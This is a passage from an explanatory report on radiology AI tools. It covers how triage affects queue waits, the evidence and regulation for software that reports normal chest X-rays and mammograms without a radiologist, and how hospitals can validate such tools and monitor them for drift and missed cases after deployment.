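Call the share of the radiologist's time that all scans take up B, and the share that flagged scans take up F, which is B × share flagged. If scans arrive at random and reading times vary randomly around the same average, the average waits are:

wait without the tool = reading time × B / (1 − B)

wait of a flagged scan = reading time × F / (1 − F)

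wait of an unflagged scan = reading time × [1 / ((1 − F) × (1 − B)) − 1]

The table applies this to the brain-bleed tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, assuming the radiologist spends 10 minutes on each scan. Without the tool, the average wait is 10 minutes if the radiologist is busy half the time and 90 minutes if they are busy 90% of the time.

| Prevalence | Busy 50%: flagged scan | Busy 50%: unflagged scan | Busy 90%: flagged scan | Busy 90%: unflagged scan |
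|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 min | 11 min | 1 min | 101 min |
| 10% | 1 min | 12 min | 2 min | 110 min |
| 30% | 2 min | 14 min | 5 min | 137 min |

In the quiet department, the tool hardly changes how long bleeds wait. In the busy one, at 10% prevalence, 95 of every 100 bleeds wait about 88 minutes less, and the five the tool misses wait about 20 minutes longer. At 30% prevalence, a missed bleed waits 47 minutes longer than without the tool, because so many true cases have moved ahead of it. False alarms also move ahead of missed bleeds. With the 74% specificity measured at the Danish hospital, a missed bleed at 10% prevalence would wait 132 minutes instead of 110.

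Averages do not show the worst cases. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. The software checked for eight findings and gave pneumothorax the highest priority.

| How the queue worked | Average time to a pneumothorax report | Longest time |
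|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 80 min | 890 min |
| AI, 82% sensitivity for pneumothorax | 36 min | 1,178 min |
| AI, 95% sensitivity for pneumothorax | 37 min | 1,293 min |
| AI, 82% sensitivity, with a maximum waiting time | 39 min | 979 min |

The longest delay rose from about 15 hours to about 20, because a missed pneumothorax could end up behind everything else. A lower threshold didn't help, because any case that was still missed had to wait behind the extra false alarms. The rule in the last row worked better. It moved any X-ray that had waited a set time to the front, whatever the AI's result, and added only three minutes on average. Each maximum is a single extreme case, so the exact differences between them mean little.

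Hospitals have measured faster reporting with these tools, but by varying amounts. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies in which reports came an average of 4 minutes sooner for brain bleeds, 12 for pulmonary embolism, 21 for stroke and 30 for chest diseases. Tools that reordered the worklist cut the time to a report by 43.7%, while those that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6%. A hospital that buys a notification tool will probably save less time than a queueing model predicts.

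*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) describes a hospital that cut the median time to detect a brain bleed from 512 minutes to 19. A reduction that large is possible only where scans otherwise wait for hours, so an emergency department that reads head scans immediately would gain almost nothing. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* (2022) cites a study in which reports came 8 minutes sooner and patients left 46 minutes sooner. The faster reports can hardly explain the whole 46 minutes, so other things at the hospital had probably changed too.

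These results are mainly averages over all patients or all true cases, and the 38-study review leaves open how to handle a positive scan that the tool has moved back in the queue. A hospital can use its own records to compare how long the bleeds that the tool missed waited with how long bleeds waited before the tool arrived. It should look at the longest waits as well as the average, and look separately at nights and weekends, when one radiologist may be covering a long queue.

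## Judging tools that report normal scans without a radiologist

Unlike a triage tool, a tool that reports normal scans by itself leaves some scans unread by a radiologist, so it uses a very low alert threshold. It reports a scan as normal only if the score is low enough to make disease very unlikely, and sends all other scans to a radiologist.

Because false alarms only send radiologists scans that they would have read anyway, specificity here measures how much work the tool saves. With a specificity of 30%, it reports 30% of the normal scans and leaves the other 70% to radiologists. Safety depends on how many serious findings are in the unread group:

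serious findings per 1,000 unread scans = 1,000 × prevalence × miss rate / share of scans unread

If 10% of patients have a serious finding, and the tool misses 1% of those and leaves half of all scans unread, the unread group contains 2 serious findings per 1,000 scans.

### A Danish study that graded the misses

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covers 1,961 consecutive adults who had a chest X-ray at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable". They could label an X-ray "unremarkable" even if it showed harmless findings from a predefined list.

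The tool was Annalise Enterprise CXR 2.2, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* Its maker didn't design it for this use. It scores up to 124 findings, 39 of them harmless, so the company rescaled the scores for the other 85 and used the highest as the overall score for the X-ray. The researchers then tried three thresholds for that score.

| Sensitivity (share of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays flagged) | Specificity (share of the 730 unremarkable X-rays left unflagged) | Remarkable X-rays left unread | Unread share of all 1,961 X-rays |
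|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% (179) | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% (344) | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% (385) | about 25 | 21% |

The middle setting saves almost twice as much work as the strictest one but has about 11 more misses. The 98.0% setting is a much worse trade-off, since it adds about 13 more misses and reports only 41 more normal X-rays. The strictest threshold depends on the scores of one or two unusual X-rays, so its sensitivity could differ noticeably on new patients.

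The researchers also compared the tool's mistakes with those in the hospitals' own radiology reports, which had a sensitivity of 87.2%. They set the tool to the same sensitivity, so the tool and the reports each missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which were the tool's. All percentages in the table are shares of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays.

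| Grade of the missed finding | Missed by the tool | Missed by the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |

Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant. Two readers with the same sensitivity can therefore pose quite different risks to patients. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Louis Plesner, who led the study, suggests that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an X-ray and the software doesn't. A radiologist who knows why the doctor ordered the X-ray may look hardest for the most dangerous possibilities.

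When its sensitivity was at least 95.4%, the tool had critical misses on no more than 1.1% of the remarkable X-rays, the same rate as the radiologists' reports. At 95.4% sensitivity it misses about 57 X-rays in total, compared with 158 for the reports, so it had to miss roughly a third as many X-rays as the radiologists to do no worse on the critical ones. Plesner therefore says that a tool reporting by itself must be more sensitive than a radiologist.

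The tool missed a rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman at all three thresholds, including the strictest. RSNA illustrates this as a critical finding, and it must be the single miss in the first row of the first table. The radiology report had missed the fracture too, so removing the radiologist would have made no difference to her. In a 67-year-old woman, the tool missed a tumour at the 98.0% setting but flagged it at both stricter settings. The radiologist had reported the tumour and sent her for CT.

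The study was retrospective, and one person graded the misses. Plesner wants a prospective trial at one of the three thresholds before hospitals adopt the method widely.

### ChestLink

Software for this job was already on sale in Europe. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a class IIb CE mark in 2022, the first for autonomous analysis of chest X-rays, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026.

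Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients in the Danish capital region. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays (1,090 of 1,100) and 99.8% of those with critical abnormalities (616 of 617). The radiology reports identified 72.3% and 93.5% respectively. The 72.3% probably understates what the radiologists noticed, since a report may leave out a harmless old scar on purpose. The reports' failure to identify 39 of 597 critical abnormalities is harder to excuse, because ChestLink missed one of 617.

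ChestLink achieved this by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28.0%), or 7.8% of all 1,529. It cleared 11.6% of X-rays from outpatients, who are more often healthy, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Oxipit says the product may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. That might be possible in a clinic for healthy people, but it is well above what the Danish hospitals could have expected.

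Part of the difference between the two Danish studies comes from how they defined "normal". In the ChestLink study, a normal X-ray had no abnormality. The 2024 study accepted harmless findings, which made more X-rays eligible for automatic reporting. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiologists have no standard definition, and want the profession or regulators to set one before hospitals use these tools. Until then, a hospital comparing two products needs to check that both companies define "normal" the same way.

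A much larger British study compared ChestLink with 82,761 routine reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the software classified 9,821 X-rays (about 12%) as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality on 426 of these (4.3%), and the researchers considered 15 clinically significant, or about 1.5 for every 1,000 X-rays the software classified as normal. The true figure could be higher because the study used existing reports as its reference standard. The researchers also used language software to sort the reports into normal and abnormal.

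AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes a clinic in Kaunas that uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers, so that healthy people can go home soon after the X-ray. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year for all purposes. It would be a good place to measure how many people return later with a disease that was visible on an X-ray ChestLink had cleared.

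### What larger studies add

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Only the Singapore and Moscow studies were prospective. The table shows how many abnormal X-rays the unread group would contain in five of the 11 studies. For most of the studies, the reviewers had reconstructed the counts from published percentages.

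| Study | Prevalence of abnormal X-rays | Sensitivity | Share of all X-rays called normal | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, ChestLink | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 77 |
| Singapore | 61% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 50 |
| Moscow, preventive check-ups | 45% | 99.9% | 54.8% | 0.9 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 0.8 |
| India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1.0 |

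The last column alone isn't enough to choose a tool. The Indian software missed a third of abnormal X-rays, yet its unread group had a far smaller share of abnormal X-rays than ChestLink's because almost everyone it examined was healthy. ChestLink missed fewer than one in 100, but its X-rays came from hospitals where most patients had something wrong. Most of the ten abnormalities it missed were minor.

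The largest prospective study is from Moscow. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025) ran three products on 575,549 check-up examinations. They found clinically significant discrepancies in about 290 people, which is 0.05% of all the examinations and about 0.09% of the unread ones.

The 99.9% sensitivity is less certain. The review lists no false alarms for this study, which is hard to believe of software set for maximum sensitivity. Perhaps the researchers counted every flagged examination as abnormal. If so, the number of abnormal examinations is too high, which makes the miss rate too low. According to the review, between 1% and 20% of screening chest X-rays usually show disease. With 290 misses, the sensitivity would be 99.7% at a prevalence of 20% and 95% at a prevalence of 1%.

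The review concludes that these systems are ready for clinical use, although it rates its evidence as low-certainty. Several of the reviewers also worked on the Moscow study, which they rated as at low risk of bias. A more cautious reading is that software can clear a useful share of chest X-rays with few serious misses, but nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial how this affects patients.

### Vara's certificate for mammograms

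In September 2026, a European certificate for Vara extended autonomous reporting to breast screening. The certificate, class IIb under the Medical Device Regulation, covers only organised screening programmes, so a woman who has found a lump still needs a radiologist to read her mammogram. The Next Web notes that Vara hasn't named the notified body that assessed the product.

Vara (2026) says a monitoring system called ATMON made the certificate possible. ATMON sets each site's alert threshold and checks for changes in mammography machines, the software's condition and daily performance. It also tracks how many women the site recalls and how many cancers it finds. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

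In a blog post, Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, argues that the algorithms were good enough some time ago and that the obstacle was keeping them safe in ordinary use. A tool can do well in a study and then get worse when a site buys a new machine or a programme invites younger women. Muff says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and that programmes short of radiologists can't keep reading each one twice. He compares the product to an aircraft's autopilot, which handles the uneventful stretches and hands control back to the pilot for the rest.

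This is the company's case for its own product, but its main point is sound. A fixed test can't show how a tool will perform on next year's machines, and automatic return to full reading is a protection that most tools lack. But it only works if readers are available to take over, and a programme that has cut its staff because half the scans need no reader couldn't quickly go back to reading them all.

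ATMON also can't detect a missed cancer on the day it happens. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, 120 of whom have cancer, and its radiologists find about 74% of the cancers in the scans they read. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 98% to 90%, the site would find about 80 cancers a year instead of 87. Chance alone produces larger changes from one year to the next. Signals such as a sudden shift in scores after a machine is replaced would probably reveal a fault sooner, but neither Vara's press release nor Muff's post gives the limits that trigger a return to full reading.

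The main objection is to the clinical evidence. Vara presents PRAIM as an important basis for the certificate, but as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested reading with the software's support, and two radiologists were responsible for every mammogram. The study's higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that it is safe to leave mammograms unread by a radiologist.

PRAIM does contain some evidence on the question, however. Radiologists reading without AI support found the 25 cancers mentioned earlier among mammograms tagged as normal. These were about 2% of all the cancers they found, and the tagged mammograms were about half of the total. If the certified product uses a similar threshold, a programme could expect to miss about one in 50 of the cancers its radiologists now find.

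### A screening programme that leaves half its scans unread

A hypothetical programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 (6 in every 1,000) have cancer. The software reports 50,000 mammograms as normal and sends the other 50,000 to radiologists. If it chose which mammograms to report as normal at random, radiologists would not read the mammograms of about 300 women with cancer.

Radiologists would have missed some of the unread cancers anyway. In the Swedish MASAI trial described earlier, standard double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8%. The last column assumes that radiologists would have found the same share of the unread cancers.

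| Software's sensitivity | Cancers left unread | Unread mammograms for each cancer among them | Cancers lost that double reading would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 3 | about 16,700 | about 2 |
| 99% | 6 | about 8,300 | about 4 |
| 98% | 12 | about 4,200 | about 9 |
| 95% | 30 | about 1,700 | about 22 |
| 90% | 60 | about 830 | about 44 |

Double reading of all 100,000 mammograms would miss about 157 of the 600 cancers. Using software with 98% sensitivity would raise the number missed to about 166, and using software with 90% sensitivity would raise it to about 201. The assumption in the last column is probably a little pessimistic, because a cancer that the software classifies as clearly normal is also likely to be hard for people to see.

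Real tools seem to be near the middle of the table. With the 2% loss in PRAIM, the programme above would miss about nine of the 443 cancers that double reading finds. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammography examinations. In a retrospective simulation, software cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, which would be about 12 cancers in the same programme.

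These losses are small next to the 157 cancers that the programme already misses, but that doesn't make them acceptable. A programme should compare autonomous reporting with the best alternative. In MASAI, AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of 80.5%. At that rate, radiologists would find 483 of the 600 cancers if they read every mammogram with AI, and about 473 if software with 98% sensitivity first removed half of the mammograms. Standard double reading finds 443. A company could therefore truthfully say that its autonomous product finds more cancers than current practice, even though radiologists would find about ten more by reading every mammogram with AI.

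The work saved also depends on what the method is compared with. Leaving half the mammograms unread and reading the rest twice would halve the number of readings. MASAI's method, in which AI chose between one reader and two, cut readings by 44% while a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so leaving half unread would save only slightly more. It would save much more if only one radiologist read the remaining half, which Vara's certificate allows. But the programme would then also miss cancers that only the second reader would have caught, and the table doesn't include those.

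### Whether to remove the reader

The best reason to let software report normal scans alone is that some patients have no radiologist available to read theirs. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that about 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. A cancer on one of those X-rays may grow for a month before anyone sees it. If software correctly cleared a tenth of the queue, radiologists would reach the other X-rays sooner.

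Removing normal scans might also make radiologists better at finding disease. In the example above, the share of mammograms with cancer roughly doubles in the half that radiologists still read, and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mainly abnormal X-rays may lose confidence in calling one normal, tire more quickly because every case is difficult, and order unnecessary tests because the software has flagged everything they see. Trainees would also see fewer normal X-rays to learn from. Nobody has measured which effects are larger. A hospital could reduce the harmful ones by mixing some cleared scans back into the radiologists' list.

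A second objection is that a report is more than a list of what is visible. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist can recommend the scan after reading the request, but software that analyses only the image has no basis for doing so. A hospital could partly address this by excluding such patients from autonomous reporting and telling doctors plainly that no radiologist has seen the image.

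Hospitals also have a harder time learning from mistakes. They normally find reading errors by having a second radiologist check some reports, and these checks stop when no radiologist reads the scans, unless the hospital deliberately keeps them. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the tool has cleared. Responsibility is also unsettled, because manufacturers' instructions usually make the clinician who uses a tool responsible for the result, which makes little sense when no clinician has used it.

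Patients may not accept normal scans being reported without a radiologist, even if the data support it. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

On balance, autonomous reporting is easiest to justify where the wait for a radiologist is long, serious disease is rare and the software very rarely misses critical findings. Check-up X-rays come closer to meeting these conditions than emergency X-rays do. In breast screening, the case is weaker if a programme can still give every mammogram at least one human reader, because MASAI's method then offers most of the saving at less risk.

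### Where the law allows it

A CE mark allows a company to sell the product, but national rules determine whether a hospital may use it without a radiologist. Nash and colleagues say UK medical radiation regulations require a human to sign off each report, so autonomous reporting is currently illegal there. Data protection law may also give patients the right to refuse a diagnosis made entirely by software. Vara likewise says each programme's adoption will depend on national guidelines, and Muff doesn't expect programmes to start immediately.

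In the United States, none of the four FDA rules described earlier covers software that reports a scan as normal without a reader. The triage rule comes closest, but it requires every scan to stay in the queue. A company would probably need a De Novo classification, the route IDx-DR took in 2018 when it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Mammograms present a further obstacle because federal law requires each report to name the physician who interpreted the images.

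Companies seeking to sell there are instead developing tools that draft reports for a radiologist to review and sign, such as Aidoc's First Read. In practice, these tools could differ little from those that report without a radiologist, because a radiologist who signs hundreds of drafts a day may only glance at the normal ones. A hospital that uses such a tool should therefore measure how often its radiologists correct drafts in which a scan is wrongly reported as normal.

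## Checking performance locally and after the tool goes live

Studies and certificates describe how a tool, often an earlier version of it, performed on patients elsewhere. A hospital therefore has to test the tool on its own scans before relying on it, and keep checking afterwards, because its patients, scanners and software will change.

Professional bodies recommend similar steps. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first guidance on using imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which advises hospitals to test each tool on local data against criteria agreed beforehand, and then to monitor it continuously. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists gives similar advice in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) sets out four phases: validation,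 deployment (limited at first), assessment of the tool's value, and surveillance. The Radiological Society of North America warns that even minor changes to the software, the images or the clinical setting can alter a tool's output enough to matter.

In the European Union, radiologists share the duty to monitor tools after sale. But only 29% of the hospitals, departments and clinicians using medical AI say they know the relevant rules, according to Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno and colleagues in AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*.

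### Testing the tool before anyone relies on it

A hospital can start with a silent trial, the "shadow" use mentioned earlier. Clinicians don't see the tool's results, so the hospital can compare them with radiologists' reports that the tool hasn't influenced. Experts then review the scans on which the tool and the reports disagree, using later scans or other follow-up where the answer is still unclear.

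A hospital can also run the tool on its archive, which supplies positive cases faster. Suppose the hospital does 20,000 head scans a year and 1% show a bleed. A three-month silent trial would include about 50 bleeds, and if the tool caught 47 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. Eighteen months of archived scans would contain about 300 bleeds. But only live scans show whether every scan reaches the tool and how quickly results come back. The incidental-clot tool described earlier failed to analyse a fifth of eligible scans, which a silent trial would reveal within days.

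The American College of Radiology wants the test scans to come from a variety of machines and vary in image quality, and it wants the hospital to set its criteria before the test. For example, the hospital could decide to accept the brain-bleed tool only if the test rules out a miss rate of 10% or more. With 300 archived bleeds, the tool could then miss at most 21. A tool with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 5% of the time. The hospital needs similar rules for false alarms, unprocessed scans and important groups of patients.

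A silent trial also gives a rough estimate of how much the tool could help. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests counting the cases that the tool flagged but the original reports missed, then dividing by all confirmed cases. If a trial confirms 100 pneumothoraces and only the tool found four of them, the result is 4%. The actual benefit would probably be smaller, since radiologists reject some correct flags.

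If the tool passes, a few radiologists use it first, and the hospital records how often they accept or reject its output. From this point their reports are no longer independent of the tool, because radiologists who follow it will agree with it more often even if its accuracy has not improved. The silent trial is therefore a better baseline for later comparisons. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment Fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) tells departments to record their initial performance figures for this purpose.

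Before full use, the hospital should also decide who may switch the tool off, for what reasons, and how staff would work without it. The Royal College gives the example of a pneumothorax tool that disagrees with radiologists in 3% of cases in one audit and 8% in the next. It suggests reviewing the disagreements and monitoring the tool more closely until the cause is clear. If each audit covered 100 cases, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, but a rise from 12 to 32 in audits of 400 almost certainly isn't.

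### The written safety case

English health service standards require a written safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. According to NHS guidance, a hospital has the right to see the manufacturer's safety case report. The report lists the risks the manufacturer has identified, the controls built into the product, and any controls left to the hospital. The hospital must then assess the risks of using the tool in its own departments.

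The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical case that shows why the hospital's own assessment matters. An emergency department uses a triage tool for head CT that isn't approved for children. A radiographer sees an abnormality on a child's scan but alerts nobody, assuming that the tool will move the scan up the queue. The tool doesn't, and the report on the child's brain bleed comes several hours late. A hospital could record this risk in its hazard log, the list of possible harms on which a safety case rests:

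| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A child's scan that shows a bleed waits in the ordinary queue |
| Cause | The tool doesn't assess children, and staff assume that it does |
| Control | The reporting system moves every child's head scan to the top of the list |
| Evidence that the control works | A monthly check of how long children's scans waited |

The fictional department adopts the control in the third row only after the delay. A good safety case would have led it to do so before the tool went live.

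Health organisations must currently "have regard to" the two standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to bind both hospitals and software suppliers. NHS England is reviewing the standards, and its consultation closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Focus groups for the review identified AI governance as a critical gap and wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after introduction. A hospital can therefore follow the current standards without a good plan for detecting a fall in sensitivity.

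### Why missed cases are hard to count

Sensitivity is the hardest measure to monitor because nothing distinguishes a missed bleed from the thousands of other unflagged scans. The FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition partly because of this difficulty.

Experts can check for missed cases by re-reading a random sample of unflagged scans, but when prevalence is low, the sample must be large to detect a fall in sensitivity. At a prevalence of 1%, the brain-bleed tool leaves 8,915 of every 10,000 scans unflagged, and five of those show a bleed. An audit of 1,000 unflagged scans would therefore find about half a missed case on average, and 57% of such audits would find none. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, the average would rise to 1.7, but nearly one audit in five would still find none. To have about an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the experts would have to re-read about 6,000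 unflagged scans.

The table shows how the same fall would affect several measures, assuming that specificity stays at 90% and radiologists find every bleed the tool misses.

| Measure | Sensitivity of 95% | Sensitivity of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans flagged | 10.85% | 10.75% |
| PPV | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| NPV | 99.94% | 99.83% |
| Missed bleeds in a random audit of 1,000 unflagged scans | 0.6 | 1.7 |
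| Bleeds that radiologists report on unflagged scans, per 10,000 scans | 5 | 15 |
| Missed bleeds when the tool re-analyses 200 stored scans with known bleeds | 10 | 30 |

The tool misses three times as many bleeds, but the first three measures hardly change. The last two change much more, and they take far less expert time than a large random audit.

### Better ways to find missed cases

With most tools, a radiologist reads every scan, so the reports already record many of the tool's misses. The hospital can search the reports of unflagged scans for bleeds and have an expert check any it finds. At 5,000 scans a quarter, it would expect to find 2.5 misses if the tool's sensitivity were 95%, and 7.5 if it fell to 85%. If the hospital investigated whenever it found six or more misses in a quarter, it would have a false alarm about once every six years and would detect the fall within the first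 quarter about three times in four.

Language models can do the searching. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a group of open-source models that read radiology reports to check a commercial brain-bleed triage tool. The study used a group because individual models vary in how well they read reports. Even a low error rate matters when bleeds are rare. If the models wrongly found a bleed in 1% of the normal reports on unflagged scans, they would produce about 45 false disagreements with the tool each quarter, alongside the two or three real ones, so an expert still has to check the results before the hospital calculates sensitivity. The Royal College of Radiologists considers unchecked results adequate for following trends if the hospital always uses the same method.

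This method can't find bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed. In Stockholm, the first reader missed seven of the 17 bleeds that Aidoc's tool missed, so that reader's reports would have revealed only ten. If radiologists start to read unflagged scans less carefully, disagreements will fall even though patients are less safe. The method also can't be used if a tool reports scans without a radiologist, because there is no radiologist's report to compare with the tool's.

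Later diagnoses can reveal some of these shared misses. A hospital can look for patients who return with a bleed within a few weeks of an unflagged scan, and a screening programme can match its records with a cancer registry. This evidence depends on neither the tool nor the first radiologist. But some of the bleeds will have started after the scan, some patients will have gone to another hospital, and interval cancers take years to appear. By then, a different version of the tool may be in use.

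A set of stored scans with known answers gives a much faster check on a new version. The scans stay the same, so any change in the results must come from the software. A set with 200 bleeds has as many as the example hospital sees in a year. RSNA wants practices to have long-term access to earlier versions, which would let them make this comparison. The vendor shouldn't train the tool on these scans, and the hospital needs to add recent ones, because old images can't reveal a problem with a new scanner. Slipping known cases into the radiologists' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms, tests the readers as well as the software.

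A hospital will probably need several of these methods. A reasonable combination for the brain-bleed tool would be checking disagreements continuously, testing it on stored scans after every update, and auditing a small random sample for shared misses.

### What a change in the flag rate means

The flag rate, or share of scans flagged, is a poor guide to sensitivity but can reveal other problems quickly. Measuring it requires no reference standard, and with 5,000 scans per quarter, it rarely changes by more than a percentage point by chance.

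If the share of scans flagged rises from 11% to 18.5%, prevalence may have gone from 1% to 10%, or specificity may have fallen to about 82% (see the section on prevalence). Checking 100 flagged scans would distinguish the two, because about 51 would show a bleed if prevalence had risen and about five if specificity had fallen. The table lists further clues.

| Cause of a higher flag rate | Share of flags that are correct | Where and when the change appears | Results on stored scans |
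|---|---|---|---|
| More patients have the disease | Rises | On all machines, and radiologists also report more disease | Unchanged |
| A new scanner or new image processing | Usually falls | On the affected machines, from the day of the change | Unchanged |
| A new version of the tool | Usually falls if the tool has become more sensitive | On all machines, from the day of the update | Changed |
| More healthy patients have look-alike findings | Falls | In the clinics or wards that send those patients | Unchanged |

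To use these clues, the hospital has to know what changed and when. Since October 2024, UK radiation rules have required an inventory of image-reading software, including the current version and the year it was installed. The year is too vague for this purpose, so the hospital should record the exact date, along with any changes to its scanners.

A steady flag rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed. If prevalence fell from 10% to 5% while specificity fell from 90% to about 85.5%, the tool would still flag 18.5% of scans, but the share of correct flags would drop from 51% to 26%.

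### Detecting and identifying shifts automatically

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues at Imperial College London have automated part of this work. Their method, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, needs no labels for the recent scans. It compares them with a reference set of up to 2,000 images (4,000 for mammography) that represents the data used to validate the tool:

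1. It compares the tool's scores on the two sets. It also compares the images themselves, using a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance.
2. If either comparison shows a difference, it estimates the new prevalence from the tool's scores and resamples the reference set to match.
3. It then repeats the comparisons. If the images no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed. If the adjustment has removed a difference in the scores, prevalence has changed as well.

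The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and repeated each test 200 times.

| What had changed | Recent images | Shifts correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source of the images | 500 (250 examinations for mammography) | 89% |
| Prevalence and image characteristics together | 1,000 | 85% |

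With 250 mammography examinations, comparing scores alone detected only a quarter of the scanner changes, while nearly all the methods that compared images detected at least 80% of them.

These results are encouraging, but Roschewitz and colleagues created the shifts by resampling public datasets, and changes in a working hospital may be messier. At a prevalence of 1%, 500 scans contain only about five bleeds, so the method would probably need many more scans to detect a change in prevalence. The tests also raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a hospital that tested weekly could expect two or three false alarms a year. Someone also still has to check labelled cases, because the method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population or show whether a shift has made the tool less accurate.

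Hospital groups also have to decide whether to monitor their sites together or separately. If the flag rate at one of ten equally busy hospitals jumps from 11% to 21%, the combined rate rises only to 12%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), from the imaging company Quibim, simulated a group of hospitals using a model that predicts how breast cancers respond to treatment. Monitoring each site separately detected shifts better than monitoring the combined results, improving the F1 score by 1.4% to 10.3%.

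### Known failures and missing reports

Some of the clearest failures followed routine updates. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software of its mammography system. The AI tool's recall rate then tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, although the AI tool hadn't changed. Resetting the tool's threshold for the new software brought the recall rate back to an acceptable level and kept sensitivity high.

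In the College's other example, an update changed a tool that measures lung nodules on CT. When the hospital ran both versions on the same scans, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Doctors who compared a patient's new measurement with one from the old version could have mistaken the effect of the update for nodule growth. The comparison doesn't show which version was right.

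The breast-screening failure was easy to notice because the tool flagged far too many cases. An update that made a tool miss more disease would be harder to notice. The Royal College also cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about a tool that failed to detect a brain bleed in a child, and a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of AI devices.

Official figures on recalls and adverse events are a poor measure of how often such failures happen. A recall, which for software may mean a corrective update instead of withdrawal, can begin only after someone notices a fault. Radiologists who disagree with a tool rarely report it to the FDA, and RSNA describes the monitoring of AI devices after sale as underdeveloped. Few reports may therefore mean either that a tool is safe or that nobody is checking it.

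Even complete reports would be hard to interpret without the number of scans. At the example hospital, a tool working as expected misses about ten bleeds a year. Ten reports would be normal from that hospital but worrying from one with a tenth as many scans. Individual reports are more useful for revealing unexpected types of error, such as missing a large, obvious finding. The Royal College tells UK staff to report incidents, including those that almost caused an injury, to the MHRA themselves, whether or not the vendor is involved.

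### The FDA's questions and the American registry

The FDA has asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, and how to detect and correct changes in it over time. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025, and the request doesn't oblige manufacturers or hospitals to do anything. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included performance measures, data sources, the results that should trigger a response, and how people use the tools.

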